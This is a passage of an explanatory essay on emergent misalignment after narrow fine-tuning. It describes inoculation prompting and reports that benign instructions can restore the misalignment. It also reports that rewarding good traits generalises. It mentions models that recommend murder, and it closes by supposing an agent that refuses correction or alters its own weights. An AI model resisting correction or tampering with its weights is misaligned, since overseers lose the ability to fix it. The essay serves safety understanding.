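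Researchers have also tried to prevent the change during training. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. The model can produce the bad answers by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that one sentence describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. But Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent instructions of a similar form, such as telling the model to be honest and direct, could bring the misalignment back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage of training. Its best-documented version reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, which is no better on average than inoculation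 prompting.

Inoculation is useful to a company that knows its data contains bad behaviour it can't remove. A careless developer doesn't know his data contains any, and if he did, he could correct the examples, as *Correct, Don't Delete* recommends, or leave them out. He would do better to ask the model a varied set of questions before and after fine-tuning, some in the same format as his training data, and compare the answers.

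### Good traits spread too

The same tendency to generalise can help developers. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits improved its behaviour on other subjects and when people tried to provoke it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on examples that followed written ethical principles made them safer, even in categories the researchers had left out of the examples. The researchers started from a model trained only to be helpful, so there was more room for improvement than in most commercial models.

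The experiments support Yudkowsky's warning about tinkering, since a single training run on one subject made models worse on many others. But he didn't expect the parts of good behaviour to be so closely connected that a little secure code could make a model stop recommending murder. This connection means an amateur can repair a model without listing everything people value, though the repair may not reach situations the amateur hasn't tested, as the Python questions showed.

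Repair was also easy because these models only answered questions and couldn't refuse the change, as Gandhi would. An agent might have access to the files that contain its own weights, so its owner should keep copies of the original model and the test questions where the agent can't change them.
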